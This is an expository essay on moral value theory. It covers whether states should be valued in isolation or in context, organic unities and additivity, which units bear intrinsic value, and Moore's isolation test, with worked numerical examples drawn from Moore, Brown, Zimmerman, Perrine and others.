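# How to evaluate outcomes when value depends on context

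## What it means to judge a state in isolation or in context

Value theory is the part of moral philosophy that studies which things are good or bad, and how good or bad they are. Value theorists have long disagreed about whether to judge a state of affairs alone or together with the rest of the situation it belongs to. The two methods sometimes give opposite answers.

Pleasure in another person's pain is the usual example. Mary is suffering, and John enjoys her suffering. Described only as "John is pleased", his state looks good. If Mary's suffering counts as −10 and John's pleasure as +5, the total is −5, which is better than the −10 if nobody enjoyed her suffering. Heathwood (2013) observes in *Organic Unities* that anyone who simply sums the parts seems committed to saying that taking pleasure in someone's suffering improves matters. Many philosophers think it makes them worse.

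A "state" here means a way things are or could be, large or small. An "outcome" is everything that would be the case if someone chose a given option, including the history behind it. "Value" means a state's value for the world, which can differ from its value for a particular person. Zimmerman (2015), in *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities*, applies this distinction to John, whose malicious pleasure may make his own life go better while making the world, to that extent, worse.

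### Three ways context can matter

Context can matter by changing what a thing causes. An innocent pleasure might set off a catastrophe, and an aspirin might do nothing except stop a headache. Everyone agrees that a thing's usefulness varies with its surroundings in this way, even people who think the pleasure itself is equally good wherever it occurs.

Context can also matter because of how a state relates to the rest of the outcome, even if neither affects the other. Suppose that Mary never hears of John's enjoyment, John is no crueller afterwards, and the enjoyment has no other consequences. It still strikes many people as bad because of how it relates to something else in the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) reports a simpler case from the British philosopher W. D. Ross. In one outcome a good person is happy and a bad person is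 unhappy; in another the good person is unhappy and the bad person is happy. Both outcomes contain one good character, one bad character, one happy life and one unhappy life, yet Ross thought the first was better. If he was right, we can't determine how good an outcome is just by listing its ingredients and giving each a value.

The remaining way value can depend on context is through the comparison set, the outcomes against which a given outcome is ranked. Perhaps A is better than B when only those two are available, but worse than B once C is available too, even though A and B themselves haven't changed. This idea is stranger than dependence on the rest of the outcome, and the philosopher Larry Temkin has done the most to develop it.

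The discussion below covers how value depends on the rest of the outcome and on the comparison set. It mentions causes and effects only where they might be mistaken for one of these kinds of dependence. The mistake is easy to make because a valuable whole needs both its parts and the means to it. G. E. Moore (1903), in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica*, told the two apart by imagining the thing gone. If it was only a means, everything that had value is still there, but if it was a part, what remains is no longer the thing that had the value. For example, a museum ticket is a means to seeing a painting, and the experience would have been exactly as good if the visitor had walked in free. Seeing the painting is a part of the experience, and without it there is no experience of the painting to value.

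### The basic terms

Intrinsic value is the value something has for its own sake. The traditional way to reach the idea is to keep asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good, perhaps, because it brings them pleasure. Eventually the answer is that the thing is just good, which means it has intrinsic value. Instrumental value is the value something has because of what it causes or prevents. If an evening's music has an intrinsic value of 10 and the ticket has none, the ticket may have an instrumental value of 10, but the total is still 10 because adding the two would count the music twice.

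The word "intrinsic" also suggests that a thing's value depends only on its non-relational properties, those it has regardless of how it relates to anything else. This section treats that as a separate claim, the intrinsicality thesis, which some philosophers deny. Shelly Kagan, for example, has suggested that the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation may be good for its own sake because of its history. To avoid prejudging the matter, authors such as Zimmerman use "final value" for what this section calls intrinsic value.

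Additivity is the claim that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. For example, three independent goods worth 10, 20 and 30 make a whole worth 60. The parts being added must not overlap, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses these same figures to show why. Each pair of goods is also a part of the whole, and the three pairs are worth 30, 40 and 50. Adding the pairs to the single goods gives 180 instead of 60. Someone therefore has to decide which parts to count.

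Moore called a whole an "organic unity" when its value differs from the sum of its parts' values. He thought such wholes were common, and that the value of one "bears no regular proportion to the sum of the values of its parts". His example was the awareness of a beautiful object. The object has little value when no one observes it, and awareness by itself has little value, but awareness of the object has a great deal.

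Contributory value is the difference a part makes to the value of a particular whole. It equals the part's own value where additivity holds, but differs from it where additivity fails. Fletcher (2010), in *Brown and Moore's Value Invariabilism vs Dancy's Variabilism*, illustrates this difference with figures. A man, A, takes pleasure in the belief that B admires him. On Moore's view, which Fletcher is illustrating, the pleasure has a value of +5 whether or not the belief is true. The last two columns below follow from Fletcher's figures by subtraction. The interaction term is the value of the combination minus the sum of the values of its parts.

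| B's real attitude to A | Value of the attitude | Value of A's pleasure | Value of the two together | Contributory value of the pleasure | Interaction term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admiration | +5 | +5 | +20 | +15 | +10 |
| Indifference | 0 | +5 | +3 | +3 | −2 |
| Loathing | −5 | +5 | −10 | −5 | −10 |

The pleasure's own value stays the same, yet adding it to B's loathing lowers the total from −5 to −10. Moore saw no contradiction in this. He compared inferring that a part must share the value of its whole to inferring that, because there are two stones, each stone is two.

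Separability requires only that the ranking of two options not depend on the parts they have in common. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, discusses a view inspired by Immanuel Kant that breaks this condition, on which happiness is a good addition to a virtuous person's life and a bad addition to a vicious person's. He assigns 6 to a person's being virtuous and happy, 4 to virtuous and unhappy, 2 to vicious and unhappy, and 0 to vicious and happy. Being happy rather than unhappy therefore raises the value by 2 if the person is virtuous and lowers it by 2 if the person is vicious. On these figures, happiness and unhappiness cannot be ranked without knowing whether the person is virtuous or vicious, which is the part the two options share.

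Separability is a weaker condition than additivity. Suppose a whole's value is the product of its parts' scores, all of which are positive. Replacing a part that scores 3 with one that scores 4 would then always make the whole better, whatever the other parts were, so the order would be separable. But the value would not be additive, because a whole with parts scoring 2 and 4 would be worth 8, while the sum of the scores is 6.

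### Three claims under the name "holism"

Writers often call one side "holist", which can mislead readers because they have used the word for at least three claims that a person could accept or reject separately.

One claim is that the parts of a whole keep the values they have elsewhere, and their combination adds further value, positive or negative. Moore held this view along with invariabilism, the view that a thing has the same intrinsic value in every context. *Two Kinds of Organic Unity* (Hurka 1998) calls the claim about wholes the "holistic" interpretation of Moore's principle. Later sections use "organic unities" in this sense.

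Another claim is that the parts themselves change value with context. On this view, John's pleasure is itself bad, though it would have been good if he had been enjoying a sunset. Jonathan Dancy is the view's best-known defender. *Are there organic unities?* (Dancy 2003) contrasts Moore's account of how a whole can differ in value from the sum of its parts with Dancy's own account, in which even intrinsic value can vary from case to case. Hurka calls this "conditionality", and others call it "conditionalism". We will call it variabilism.

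These two usages conflict. Mark Schroeder, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value*, reserves "holism" for Dancy's position and classes Moore, whom Hurka calls holistic, as an atomist. Brown (2007), in *Two Kinds of Holism about Values*, counts both Moore and Dancy as holists, but says that Moore rejects additivity while Dancy rejects invariabilism. Fletcher points out that Dancy also rejects additivity, since he allows a part to contribute less to a whole than the value it has there. Readers therefore need to know which sense of "holistic" a writer means before they can assess the claim that value is holistic.

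The third claim is that evaluation should start with the whole. In *Value Holism*, Chappell (2011) treats the whole as fundamental and says that parts get their value from how they affect its overall shape. On this approach, one evaluates a life by asking how one would most like it to go as a whole, without first scoring each moment and then combining the scores. "Holistic evaluation" here means judging an outcome directly as a whole instead of building its value from separately valued parts. In the most holistic theory that Zimmerman describes, only the entire actual world has any value, and nothing smaller is good, bad or even neutral. He suspects that the truth lies somewhere between this and the opposite extreme, on which every state has a value.

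Starting from the whole does not by itself rule out additivity. Brown shows that, whatever values complete possibilities have, one can find values for parts that add up to them, provided one may choose the parts. For example, one cannot get the four figures for virtue and happiness by adding a value for virtue or vice to a value for happiness or unhappiness. But one can get them by addition if the parts are four propositions, each of which rules out exactly one of the four combinations. A virtuous and happy person then has three of these parts, because her condition rules out the other three combinations. Brown's formula assigns −2 to ruling out "virtuous and happy", 0 to ruling out "virtuous and unhappy", +2 to ruling out "vicious and unhappy" and +4 to ruling out "vicious and happy". For the virtuous and happy person the sum is 0 + 2 + 4, or 6, as required. For the vicious and happy person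 it is −2 + 0 + 2, or 0, and the formula also gives the correct values for the other two cases.

A proposition such as "this person is not both vicious and happy" is an odd thing to value by itself, and its value of +4 was derived from the wholes, so it cannot explain them. Brown accepts this. He argues that additivity, if it requires only that the numbers sum, places almost no limit on how anyone ranks complete outcomes. It does limit the ranking once an evaluator has chosen parts that can stand alone and valued them beforehand, as most people who try to score things part by part have done.

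### Why the answer matters for ranking outcomes

People who rank outcomes have strong practical reasons to hope that values add. Suppose each outcome has some combination of ten features. If the features' values add, ten numbers are enough to rank every possible outcome. If any feature can interact with any others, the evaluator may need a separate judgment for each of the 1,024 combinations. A sum is also easy to check, because two people who disagree about the total can go through the list and find where they differ. If they had judged the outcome only as a whole, they might not be able to locate their disagreement this way.

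These advantages depend on the parts not interacting, and the total doesn't show whether they do. Suppose an evaluator learns the value of happiness by looking only at virtuous people. On Brown's figures, happiness adds 2 to their lives. She then scores a happy, vicious person by adding 2 to the 2 points for "vicious and unhappy", which gives 4 when the correct figure is 0. She added correctly, and her value for happiness was right for virtuous people, but she now ranks the happy vicious life above the unhappy one when it should be below.

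The opposite error is to see an interaction where there is none, because a hidden effect can also make a whole seem worth more than its parts. Some philosophers hold that a life of varied days is better than a life of identical ones, even when each day is equally good on its own. Heathwood records the reply that monotony causes boredom, so variety may be useful only for preventing it. If so, an evaluator who has already counted the boredom and then adds a bonus for variety counts the same effect twice.

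To avoid both errors, an evaluator has to take several steps in order. She first chooses the unit to evaluate, since "John is pleased" and "John is pleased at Mary's pain" are different states and may differ in value. She then applies Moore's isolation test by considering how good the unit would be if it existed alone. Next she varies its surroundings to see whether its contribution stays the same. If the contribution changes, she has to decide whether to attribute the change to the value of the part or of the whole. Only then can she combine moments into lives and lives into populations. Finally, she compares the complete outcomes and considers whether adding another option would change their ranking.

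## Choosing the unit to be valued

An evaluator has to specify what she is valuing before she can say how good it is. It might be an object such as a painting or a pen, a fact about that object, a single state such as one person's being pleased, a whole life, or a complete possible world. Whatever falls outside the unit she picks is its context. If she evaluates "John is pleased", Mary's pain is context, and she may conclude that the value of John's pleasure depends on its context. She could instead evaluate "John is pleased at Mary's pain". That description includes the pain, so she can call the state bad without mentioning context.

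Philosophers disagree about which units can have intrinsic value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Moore attributed it at different times to objects such as books, to people's consciousness of objects, to the existence of objects and to the states of objects. Several later writers attributed it to only one kind of thing. Panayot Butchvarov chose properties, such as being happy. Roderick Chisholm chose states of affairs, whether or not they ever come about, and Ross chose facts, which are states of affairs that actually come about. The choice matters when someone compares two options. At most one of the outcomes will come about, so on Ross's view at least one of them has no value to compare. Miles Tucker, who follows Ross here, replies that the person comparing them can still ask what value each outcome would have if it came about.

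### Objects that seem valuable because of their relations

In *A Distinction in Value* (1999), Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen refine the intrinsicality thesis, which ties intrinsic value to non-relational properties. A thing's relations to its own parts still count as internal to it. For example, having four seats is internal to a car, but having belonged to a famous driver is not. So the larger the unit, the more relations are internal to it.

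The philosopher Christine Korsgaard challenged the thesis in 1983. Philosophers had long contrasted intrinsic value with instrumental value, but Korsgaard thought that these terms belong to two separate distinctions (Langton 2007). The first is whether a thing's value comes from the thing itself or from another source. The second is whether people value it as an end or as a means. People can therefore value something for its own sake even though its value comes from another source. Korsgaard's example was a gorgeously enamelled frying pan. Its owner may treasure it for more than its use in cooking, but she would have little reason to do so if pans played no part in people's lives.

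Kagan's example of Lincoln's pen is clearer because the pen served its purpose long ago. Tucker's *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat* quotes Kagan's claim that "the world is richer for the existence of the pen". Kagan also thinks the pen would probably have no such value without its history. If he is right, two pens could have all the same internal properties and still differ in intrinsic value, so the thesis would be false of objects.

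Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen give the example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. One might object that people value the dress only as a means, because owning it connects them to someone they admire. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that the wish for a connection may explain how people came to value the dress without being the same as valuing it. Someone who idolises Diana doesn't just find the dress useful.

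They also warn against counting every outside influence as a counterexample. By the "source" of a thing's value, Korsgaard could mean the features that make it good or whatever gives those features their standing. In chess, conventions determine which moves are legal, but a player checks whether a particular move is legal by looking at the board. Similarly, human desires might give a vase its value even though people desire it only for its shape and colour. Its value would then still depend on its internal properties, and the intrinsicality thesis would still hold. The pen and the dress are harder to reconcile with the thesis because people value them for their connection with Lincoln or Diana.

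### Moving the value into a larger fact

Defenders of the thesis respond by changing the unit of value from objects to facts. On Ross's view, the enamelled pan has no intrinsic value. If anything here does, it is the fact that the pan plays a certain role in someone's life, or that something playing this role exists. The pan is good only derivatively, through its connection with that fact. Its role is external to the pan but internal to the fact, so the pan is no longer a counterexample.

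Tucker's *From an Axiological Standpoint* generalizes this move. Suppose a state is good because of some feature external to it. Nothing external is needed to explain why the wider state, the original state's having that feature, is good. Counting both states would count one value twice, so Tucker counts only the wider one, because it contains the whole explanation. His example is a friendship between Linus and Sally that is good only if it makes them happy. The happy friendship is the better unit, because it would be odd to say that the friendship is good on condition that it is happy, but that their happy friendship is not good.

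Tucker treats objects and people the same way. If Charlie is valuable because he is kind and diligent, the value belongs to Charlie's being kind and diligent. Tucker says that Zimmerman's *The Nature of Intrinsic Value* (2001) states this argument more fully. Zimmerman holds that concrete states are the bearers of intrinsic value, and argues that this value always depends on their intrinsic properties.

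In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reverse this explanation, arguing that the states, if they are valuable at all, derive their value from the things involved in them. The pen's survival is good because the pen is precious. They suspect that people find the reduction attractive because they assume that responding properly to value means preferring or promoting something, and only states can be preferred or promoted in the relevant way. But *A Distinction in Value* lists other fitting responses, such as admiration, love, respect, protection and cherishing, which people direct at things and at one another. For example, a curator can protect the pen but not the fact that Lincoln signed with it, which will remain a fact even if the pen burns.

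This reply is persuasive about what people cherish, but it doesn't show that Lincoln's pen has value for its own sake. *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat* argues that the pen can't have such value, even on the accounts of philosophers who reject the intrinsicality thesis. On one of these accounts, a thing has value for its own sake only if its value doesn't derive from the value of something else. Kagan says that the pen is valuable because of its instrumental role, but it had instrumental value only because of the value of what it helped bring about. If "because" is transitive here, the pen's value derives from the value of something else. Tucker makes a similar argument about Diana's dress, which would be worth less, or regarded differently, if she had been a villain. He concludes that these objects have sentimental value.

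To reject this argument, Kagan would have to say that the pen's role in history gives it value regardless of whether what it brought about was good. That is hard to believe, since few people would feel the same about a pen that had signed something trivial. So I would not rely much on the pen as a counterexample, though Tucker's argument would not apply to an object whose value did not depend on the value of anything else.

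The dispute matters less for ranking outcomes than it first appears to. Tucker points out that lives, outcomes and worlds are conjunctions of states. If the pen burns, both sides can record one loss of the same size, and they go wrong only if they count the value of the pen and the value of its survival separately. Tucker's move is risky, though, because anyone can answer any apparent case of context-dependence by widening the unit, until the unit is the entire world, which has no context. The intrinsicality thesis would then be safe from counterexamples but useless for valuing anything smaller, so anyone who widens the unit needs a reason to stop.

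### Counting each value once

The evaluator also needs a rule for units that overlap. With the three goods worth 10, 20 and 30, counting the pairs as well raised the total from 60 to 180, because each good appears once by itself and once in each of two pairs. This error can change how outcomes rank, because its size depends on the number of goods. A second outcome with just two goods, worth 40 each, has only those goods as proper parts, so its total stays at 80. If she counts every proper part, she ranks the first outcome above the second, 180 to 80, when the correct totals are 60 and 80.

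The same thing can happen with only one good. Perrine's *Basic Final Value and Zimmerman's The Nature of Intrinsic Value* describes a whole with three parts, A, B and C, where A is worth 10 and the others nothing. "A and B" and "A and C" are then also worth 10 each, so adding up the values of all the proper parts gives 30.

The usual remedy is to count only states that have basic intrinsic value. A state's intrinsic value is basic if it isn't explained by the intrinsic value of anything else. In Perrine's example, A has basic value, while "A and B" is good only because A is. The distinction also helps people state their theories consistently. A hedonist who says that only states of pleasure have intrinsic value can't call a whole life intrinsically good, because a life includes much besides pleasure. She can instead say that only states of pleasure have basic intrinsic value, and that a life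 has non-basic intrinsic value because of the pleasures in it.

Gilbert Harman drew attention to the need for basic value in 1967, but he did not define it precisely and knew of no way to show that all other values are sums of basic ones. Addition works for conjunctions. If John's being pleased is worth 10 and Jane's being displeased is worth −20, both together are worth −10. But it is not obvious how addition could give a value for "John is pleased or Jane is displeased", or for "John is not pleased".

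*Basic Intrinsic Value* (Feldman 2000) lists features that a basic state must have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one is that its value has a definite size, and another is that no organic unity can defeat that value. Feldman claims that the value of a whole world is a sum of basic values, but not that every intrinsic value is. An evaluator can't know that no organic unity defeats a state's value until she has checked how the state combines with others, so she can't use this requirement to pick her units before looking for interactions.

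Zimmerman says, roughly, that a state has basic intrinsic value if it has intrinsic value and none of its proper parts do. He also denies that states formed with "or" or "not" have any intrinsic value, even zero, because they leave too much open. This removes Harman's difficult cases and lets Zimmerman treat all intrinsic value as a sum. He calls states that say too little "evaluatively inadequate" and states that say more than their value depends on "evaluatively superfluous". The second category gives the missing reason to stop widening a unit, which is that further detail would not change its value.

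### Whether a basic state can have valuable parts

Perrine argues that Zimmerman's definition leads to a contradiction, given one further assumption. Suppose that George's experiencing great pleasure in his beer has basic value. George can't experience great pleasure without experiencing some pleasure, and on Zimmerman's own account of parts, the less specific state is a part of the more specific one. The further assumption is that George's experiencing some pleasure also has value, though not basic value. Then a state with basic value has a valuable part, which Zimmerman's definition forbids.

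Zimmerman never makes this assumption, and he can avoid the contradiction by saying that "George experiences some pleasure" is too vague to have value. Perrine replies that this has strange results in other cases. If "Carla performed a virtuous act" and "Anita performed a vicious act" are also too vague to have value, it is hard to see why anyone should prefer Carla's act to Anita's, knowing only that much about them.

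Zimmerman's refusal rests on the principle that two states attributing the same property must have the same value. Suppose Carla performs one virtuous act by courageously defending an innocent person and another by promptly paying her electricity bill. Describing each as "Carla performed a virtuous act" attributes the same property both times, but if each state took its value from the particular act, the first would be worth more. Perrine answers by giving the vague state a range of values, from that of the least valuable kind of virtuous act to that of the most valuable. The range is the same in both cases, so Zimmerman's principle holds.

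Perrine then proposes a different definition, on which a state is basic if it attributes a property containing the right amount of information for deciding which attitudes are fitting, and no part of it does. "Carla courageously defended an innocent person" might qualify. Adding that she did it on a Tuesday doesn't change how we should regard the act, and saying only that she acted virtuously leaves out something relevant. On this definition, a basic state can have vaguer parts that are also good, provided those parts aren't basic. The evaluator counts Carla's courageous act once and leaves the vaguer description out of the total.

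Zimmerman can reject the assumption, so the objection does not prove his theory inconsistent. It does show that rejecting the assumption has a drawback, which Perrine's definition avoids while still preventing double counting. Under either definition, the evaluator must still judge which details are relevant to value.

### When additivity is a substantive claim

Brown asks whether it matters if the values of the chosen parts add up. His answer depends on whether the parts are "complete", meaning they could exist without belonging to anything larger. A bicycle pedal is complete because it can exist without a bicycle. Redness is incomplete, since nothing can be red without being scarlet, crimson or some other particular shade. Abstract parts can also be complete. The introduction to a song is an example, because a band could play it and stop there.

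Material objects generally have complete parts. For example, a gallery could cut a painting into quarters and hang each as a separate work. An evaluator can therefore value the pieces first, then ask whether their values add up to the value of the painting. Brown thinks they often won't. If a painting is good because its two halves contrast, neither half has that contrast on its own.

Propositions, which are claims that can be true or false, have parts in another sense. One proposition is part of another if the second can't be true unless the first is. For example, "snow is white" is part of "snow is white and grass is green". Most such parts are incomplete, meaning that they can't be true by themselves. Brown's example is the proposition that either you win the lottery or you are killed. It is true only if one of the two actually happens, and you would ask which before wanting it to be true.

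Brown argues from this that additivity is insignificant for propositions, because it doesn't constrain the values of complete possibilities, as his formula for virtue and happiness showed, and the values of incomplete parts make no practical difference. Someone deciding whether to benefit a virtuous person compares that person's being virtuous and happy with her being virtuous and unhappy, and doesn't need a separate intrinsic value for "happy".

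Adding the values of propositions often seems to fail because the propositions overlap. "She is virtuous" and "she is happy" each entail "she is virtuous or happy", so they share that part. Brown's formula gives "virtuous" a value of 6, "happy" a value of 2, and the shared part a value of 2. Adding 6 and 2 gives 8 for being virtuous and happy, which counts the shared part twice. Subtracting that part once gives the correct value, 6.

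Those figures also show why someone might distrust the part values, since "she is vicious" gets −2 although the two ways of being vicious are worth 2 and 0. Schwarz makes a general objection in *On Brown on the composition of value*. If two incompatible possibilities are equally good, the claim that one or the other is true should be as good as each of them, and if they differ in value, the claim's value should lie between theirs. Brown's additive values don't meet these conditions.

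Schwarz shows how probabilities could settle the lottery case. If winning is worth 10, being killed is worth −100, and death is 99 per cent likely given that one of them happens, the weighted average is −98.9. This is a sensible value for the proposition, but it changes with the odds, so it isn't an intrinsic value. Brown could accept it without giving up his thesis.

Schwarz's other, more fundamental point is that people judge a whole outcome by weighing its features, such as how much pain it contains, rather than starting with values for complete worlds and working backwards. In an earlier blog post, Schwarz suggests that value is additive over independent features of this kind, such as the level of pain and a person's net worth. Brown regards any choice of features as arbitrary if another choice would give the same values to complete worlds. They disagree about whether we have any judgements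 about features that don't come from judgements about wholes.

An example from Graham Oddie, which Brown discusses, shows how much that choice can matter. In the Kantian case of virtue and happiness, Oddie replaces happiness with getting what one deserves (being happy if virtuous and unhappy if vicious). Assigning values of 4 to virtue and 2 to getting what one deserves then reproduces all four of Brown's figures.

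| Person's condition | Value from virtue | Value from getting what she deserves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Vicious and unhappy | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Vicious and happy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If happiness is the unit, its value seems to depend on context. Choosing desert as the unit instead makes that dependence part of the unit, and the values can then be added. Oddie's features are also independent, in that a person can have both, either one alone, or neither.

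This won't work for every view. Suppose that being virtuous and happy is worth 1 and the other three conditions are worth 0. In any table built by adding two independent features, both pairs of opposite corners must have the same total. Here one pair totals 1 and the other 0, however we arrange the table. So additivity over independent features rules out some views, unlike additivity over Brown's propositions, which rules out none. Brown objects that Oddie's requirement is arbitrary, partly because it can't be met when the number of complete possibilities is prime. That is a fair criticism of the requirement as a definition of additivity, but an evaluator who wants to value features separately and then add them still has good reason to require independence.

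### A procedure for choosing units

The evaluator can start by listing every unit that might have value, and deal with repetition later. For John and Mary, the list might include "Mary is in pain", "someone is pleased", "John is pleased", "John is pleased at Mary's pain" and "John is pleased at Mary's pain on a Tuesday".

She should then keep only one of the last four candidates, because they describe the same pleasure in increasing detail. "Someone is pleased" is too vague, and the mention of Tuesday adds nothing. Choosing between the other two requires a judgement about value. A hedonist who thinks all pleasures of the same strength are equally good will keep "John is pleased", while someone who thinks it matters what a person takes pleasure in will keep "John is pleased at Mary's pain".

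Finally, the evaluator checks that each remaining unit could exist without the others. Mary could be in pain without John knowing. But if "John is pleased at Mary's pain" implies that Mary really is in pain, that state can't exist without her pain. If the evaluator allowed for Mary's suffering when she valued that state, she will count it again when she adds Mary's −10. She can avoid this by changing the unit to "John is pleased, believing that Mary is in pain", which could be true even if Mary were only pretending. But if she thinks John's pleasure is worse because the pain is real, this description leaves out something she cares about. She should then value Mary's pain and John's enjoyment of it as one unit, and take Mary's pain off the list.

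## Testing value by imagining a thing alone

Once the evaluator has listed her units, she needs a way to find out how good or bad each one is. Moore (1903) held in *Principia Ethica* that no evidence can prove or disprove a judgement about what is good in itself, and that people can only make sure they are answering that question rather than another, such as what is useful. His isolation test is meant to help the evaluator do this.

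*The Ideal*, the last chapter of the book, gives the procedure. To find out whether a thing is good at all, we suppose that it exists "in absolute isolation" and ask whether its existence would still be good. To find out whether it is better than something else, we imagine each in isolation and compare them. For example, a world containing only a bottle of aspirin seems no better than an empty world, so aspirin has no intrinsic value. A world containing only someone's enjoyment of a piece of music does seem better than an empty one.

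The test can rank things and show which are better or worse than nothing, but it doesn't supply figures such as the −10 for Mary's suffering. To establish that one enjoyment is twice as good as another, the evaluator might ask whether it is as good as two of the other. But then she is judging a pair rather than an isolated thing, and she has to assume that two are worth twice as much as one.

### From a test to a definition

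In *Ethics* (1912), Moore turns the test into a definition. A thing is intrinsically good if it would be good for it to exist "quite alone", without any accompaniments or effects. It is intrinsically bad if this would be bad, and indifferent if this would be neither good nor bad. He gives this definition while explaining a version of utilitarianism that he partly rejects, but he also relies on it when he states his own view.

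He adds a version about choice, which he treats as equivalent. Suppose someone must choose between an action whose only effect would be a certain thing and an action with no effects. If the thing is intrinsically good, she ought to choose the first action. If it is intrinsically bad, she ought to choose the second, and if it is indifferent, either choice is right.

The two versions can give different answers. In the isolation version nothing else exists, but in the choice version the thing is only the sole *effect* of the choice, and other things may already exist. In Fletcher's example, the man's pleasure passes the isolation test, but producing it and nothing else would make matters worse if the other person loathed him. The utilitarian theory Moore was explaining avoids this problem because it allows no such interactions. Anyone who allows them should use the choice version only where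 nothing already in the world would affect the result.

*Ethics* also distinguishes what is intrinsically good from what is "ultimately" good. A whole can pass the isolation test even if some of its parts would fail it. A happy life, for instance, includes hours of dreamless sleep. Moore suggests keeping "ultimately good" for things with no such parts. So passing the test shows that a whole is good, but doesn't show which of its parts are.

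### The two errors Moore wanted to prevent

One error is to treat something as good in itself because nothing good could exist without it. Every human good depends on breathable air, but a world of air and nothing else is worth no more than an empty one. According to *The Ideal*, imagining a mere means alone in this way makes its lack of intrinsic value obvious.

The other error is to credit the value of a whole to one of its parts because the remaining parts have no value alone. Moore accuses the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick of this. Sidgwick argued that knowing the truth or contemplating beauty isn't desirable in itself, apart from the feelings that go with it, and concluded that the value must lie in happiness.

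Suppose that contemplating a painting without pleasure is worth 0, and contemplating it with pleasure is worth 20. Sidgwick can't infer that the pleasure is worth 20, because he has isolated only the contemplation. If the pleasure alone is worth 2, the other 18 is an interaction term, which comes from combining the two parts and makes the pleasurable contemplation an organic unity. To find this out, the evaluator has to test each part alone and then the whole.

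### A world of pleasure alone

Moore's main target was hedonism, the view that only pleasure is intrinsically good. In *The Ideal* he compares an amount of pleasure existing by itself with enjoyments that contain the same amount. Some of these enjoyments seem much better than the pleasure alone, and others seem much worse. Since the amount of pleasure is the same throughout, it can't explain the difference.

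In *Ethics*, Moore compares whole worlds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that a hedonist must say a world containing only pleasure is better than one with slightly less pleasure that also contains knowledge, love, the enjoyment of beauty and moral qualities. Moore thought that nobody who saw this clearly could accept it. He also imagines a drunkard who gets as much pleasure from smashing crockery as someone else gets from fully appreciating *King Lear*. The hedonist must say that their states of mind are equally good.

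Moore also tried to isolate pleasure from the awareness of it. In Plato's *Philebus*, Socrates asks Protarchus whether he would accept a life of the greatest pleasures without intelligence, memory or knowledge. In such a life, Protarchus would not know that he was enjoying himself or remember having done so, and Socrates compares it to the life of an oyster. Moore concluded that consciousness of pleasure must be at least part of what is good. Hedonists can reply that they meant conscious pleasure, and Moore admits that this result does them little damage. His case therefore depends on his next step, where he imagines someone who is conscious of pleasure and nothing else. He thinks this state would not be very desirable, however much pleasure it contained.

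According to *The Ideal*, when we guard against both errors, the test shows that the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful objects are by far the most valuable things we know of, an answer so obvious that it may sound like a platitude.

### Two worlds that nobody sees

Both of these goods involve someone's experience. Moore also used the test to argue that a thing could be good without anyone experiencing it. Sidgwick had written that no one would think it rational to try to produce beauty in nature "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings". Moore replied in *Hedonism*, the third chapter of *Principia Ethica*, that he did think it rational.

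Moore asks the reader to imagine a world as beautiful as possible, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars arranged so that each adds to the beauty of the whole. He then asks the reader to imagine the ugliest possible world, "simply one heap of filth". No human being has ever lived in either world or ever could, so nobody will enjoy the first or be disgusted by the second. Moore still thinks it better that the beautiful world should exist. If we could achieve nothing better than beauty, he says, we would have a duty to make the world more beautiful.

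Moore grants that nobody will ever have to choose between an unseen beautiful world and an unseen ugly one. Real choices affect conscious beings, and he thinks some of those effects always matter more than mere beauty. He also grants that the beautiful world would be better still with people in it to enjoy it. But Sidgwick had claimed that nothing is good apart from some relation to consciousness, and a single exception would refute that.

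Conee (1980), in *Pleasure and Intrinsic Goodness*, defends hedonism against the example. He first replaces the ugly world with one that is neither beautiful nor ugly, since someone might prefer the beautiful world to the ugly one only because ugliness is bad. That preference would leave open whether beauty is good.

Conee's main objection is that the reader enjoys imagining the beautiful world, and this enjoyment may affect her judgement. Moore encourages this enjoyment by telling her to fill the world with whatever she most admires. Conee compares the beautiful world to one without consciousness where, by coincidence, randomly moving atoms reproduce the sight and sound of the person who told you the funniest story you have heard lately, telling it again. We can hardly help liking this world more than an empty void, and we are tempted to call it better, but on reflection we realise that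 we are only amused by the thought of it. Conee believes we can come to the same realisation about unseen beauty.

The analogy is a good reason to distrust a quick preference for the beautiful world, but it doesn't prove that unseen beauty is worthless. Moore could answer that being funny just means tending to amuse people, whereas being beautiful means more than tending to please them. He would then need an argument about the nature of beauty, which the isolation test can't provide.

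Moore seems to have changed his mind. Dall'Agnol (2003), in *Intrinsic Value*, points out that *Ethics* limits intrinsic goods to things that contain some feeling and some other form of consciousness. The unseen, beautiful world contains neither. Moore states the limit tentatively, but it conflicts with what he had said nine years earlier. Dall'Agnol thinks Moore was moving between two ideas of intrinsic value, one being the value a thing would have if it existed alone and the other the value of an experience worth having for its own sake. The second idea excludes that world because it contains no experiences.

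Moore's later writings don't settle the matter. According to Dall'Agnol, he came to accept that people might not use "intrinsically good" in the sense he gave it in *Ethics*, and that his definition might be self-contradictory. He then explained the term through the idea of an experience worth having, but later called this explanation "a sheer mistake" about how he had been using the word.

### Chisholm's two versions

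Roderick Chisholm tried to keep the idea behind the test without requiring anything to exist entirely alone. He proposed in 1978 that, roughly, a state is intrinsically good if its goodness could be the only goodness in a world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an "ontological" version of the test because it depends on what a possible world contains.

In this version of the test, the imagined world may contain other things, as long as they add no goodness beyond that of the thing being tested. A person's pleasure needs a person to feel it, but it could still be the only good thing in a world. Aspirin fails the test because it is good only if the relief it brings is good, so any world where aspirin is good must also contain the goodness of that relief.

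Eva Bodanszky and Earl Conee criticized this definition in 1981. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they showed that its details are unacceptable, though the general idea is still promising. Dall'Agnol reports their point that a critic can deny that the pleasant state in Chisholm's example has any intrinsic value. The definition can't settle that dispute, because to apply it we must already know what is good in the world we are imagining.

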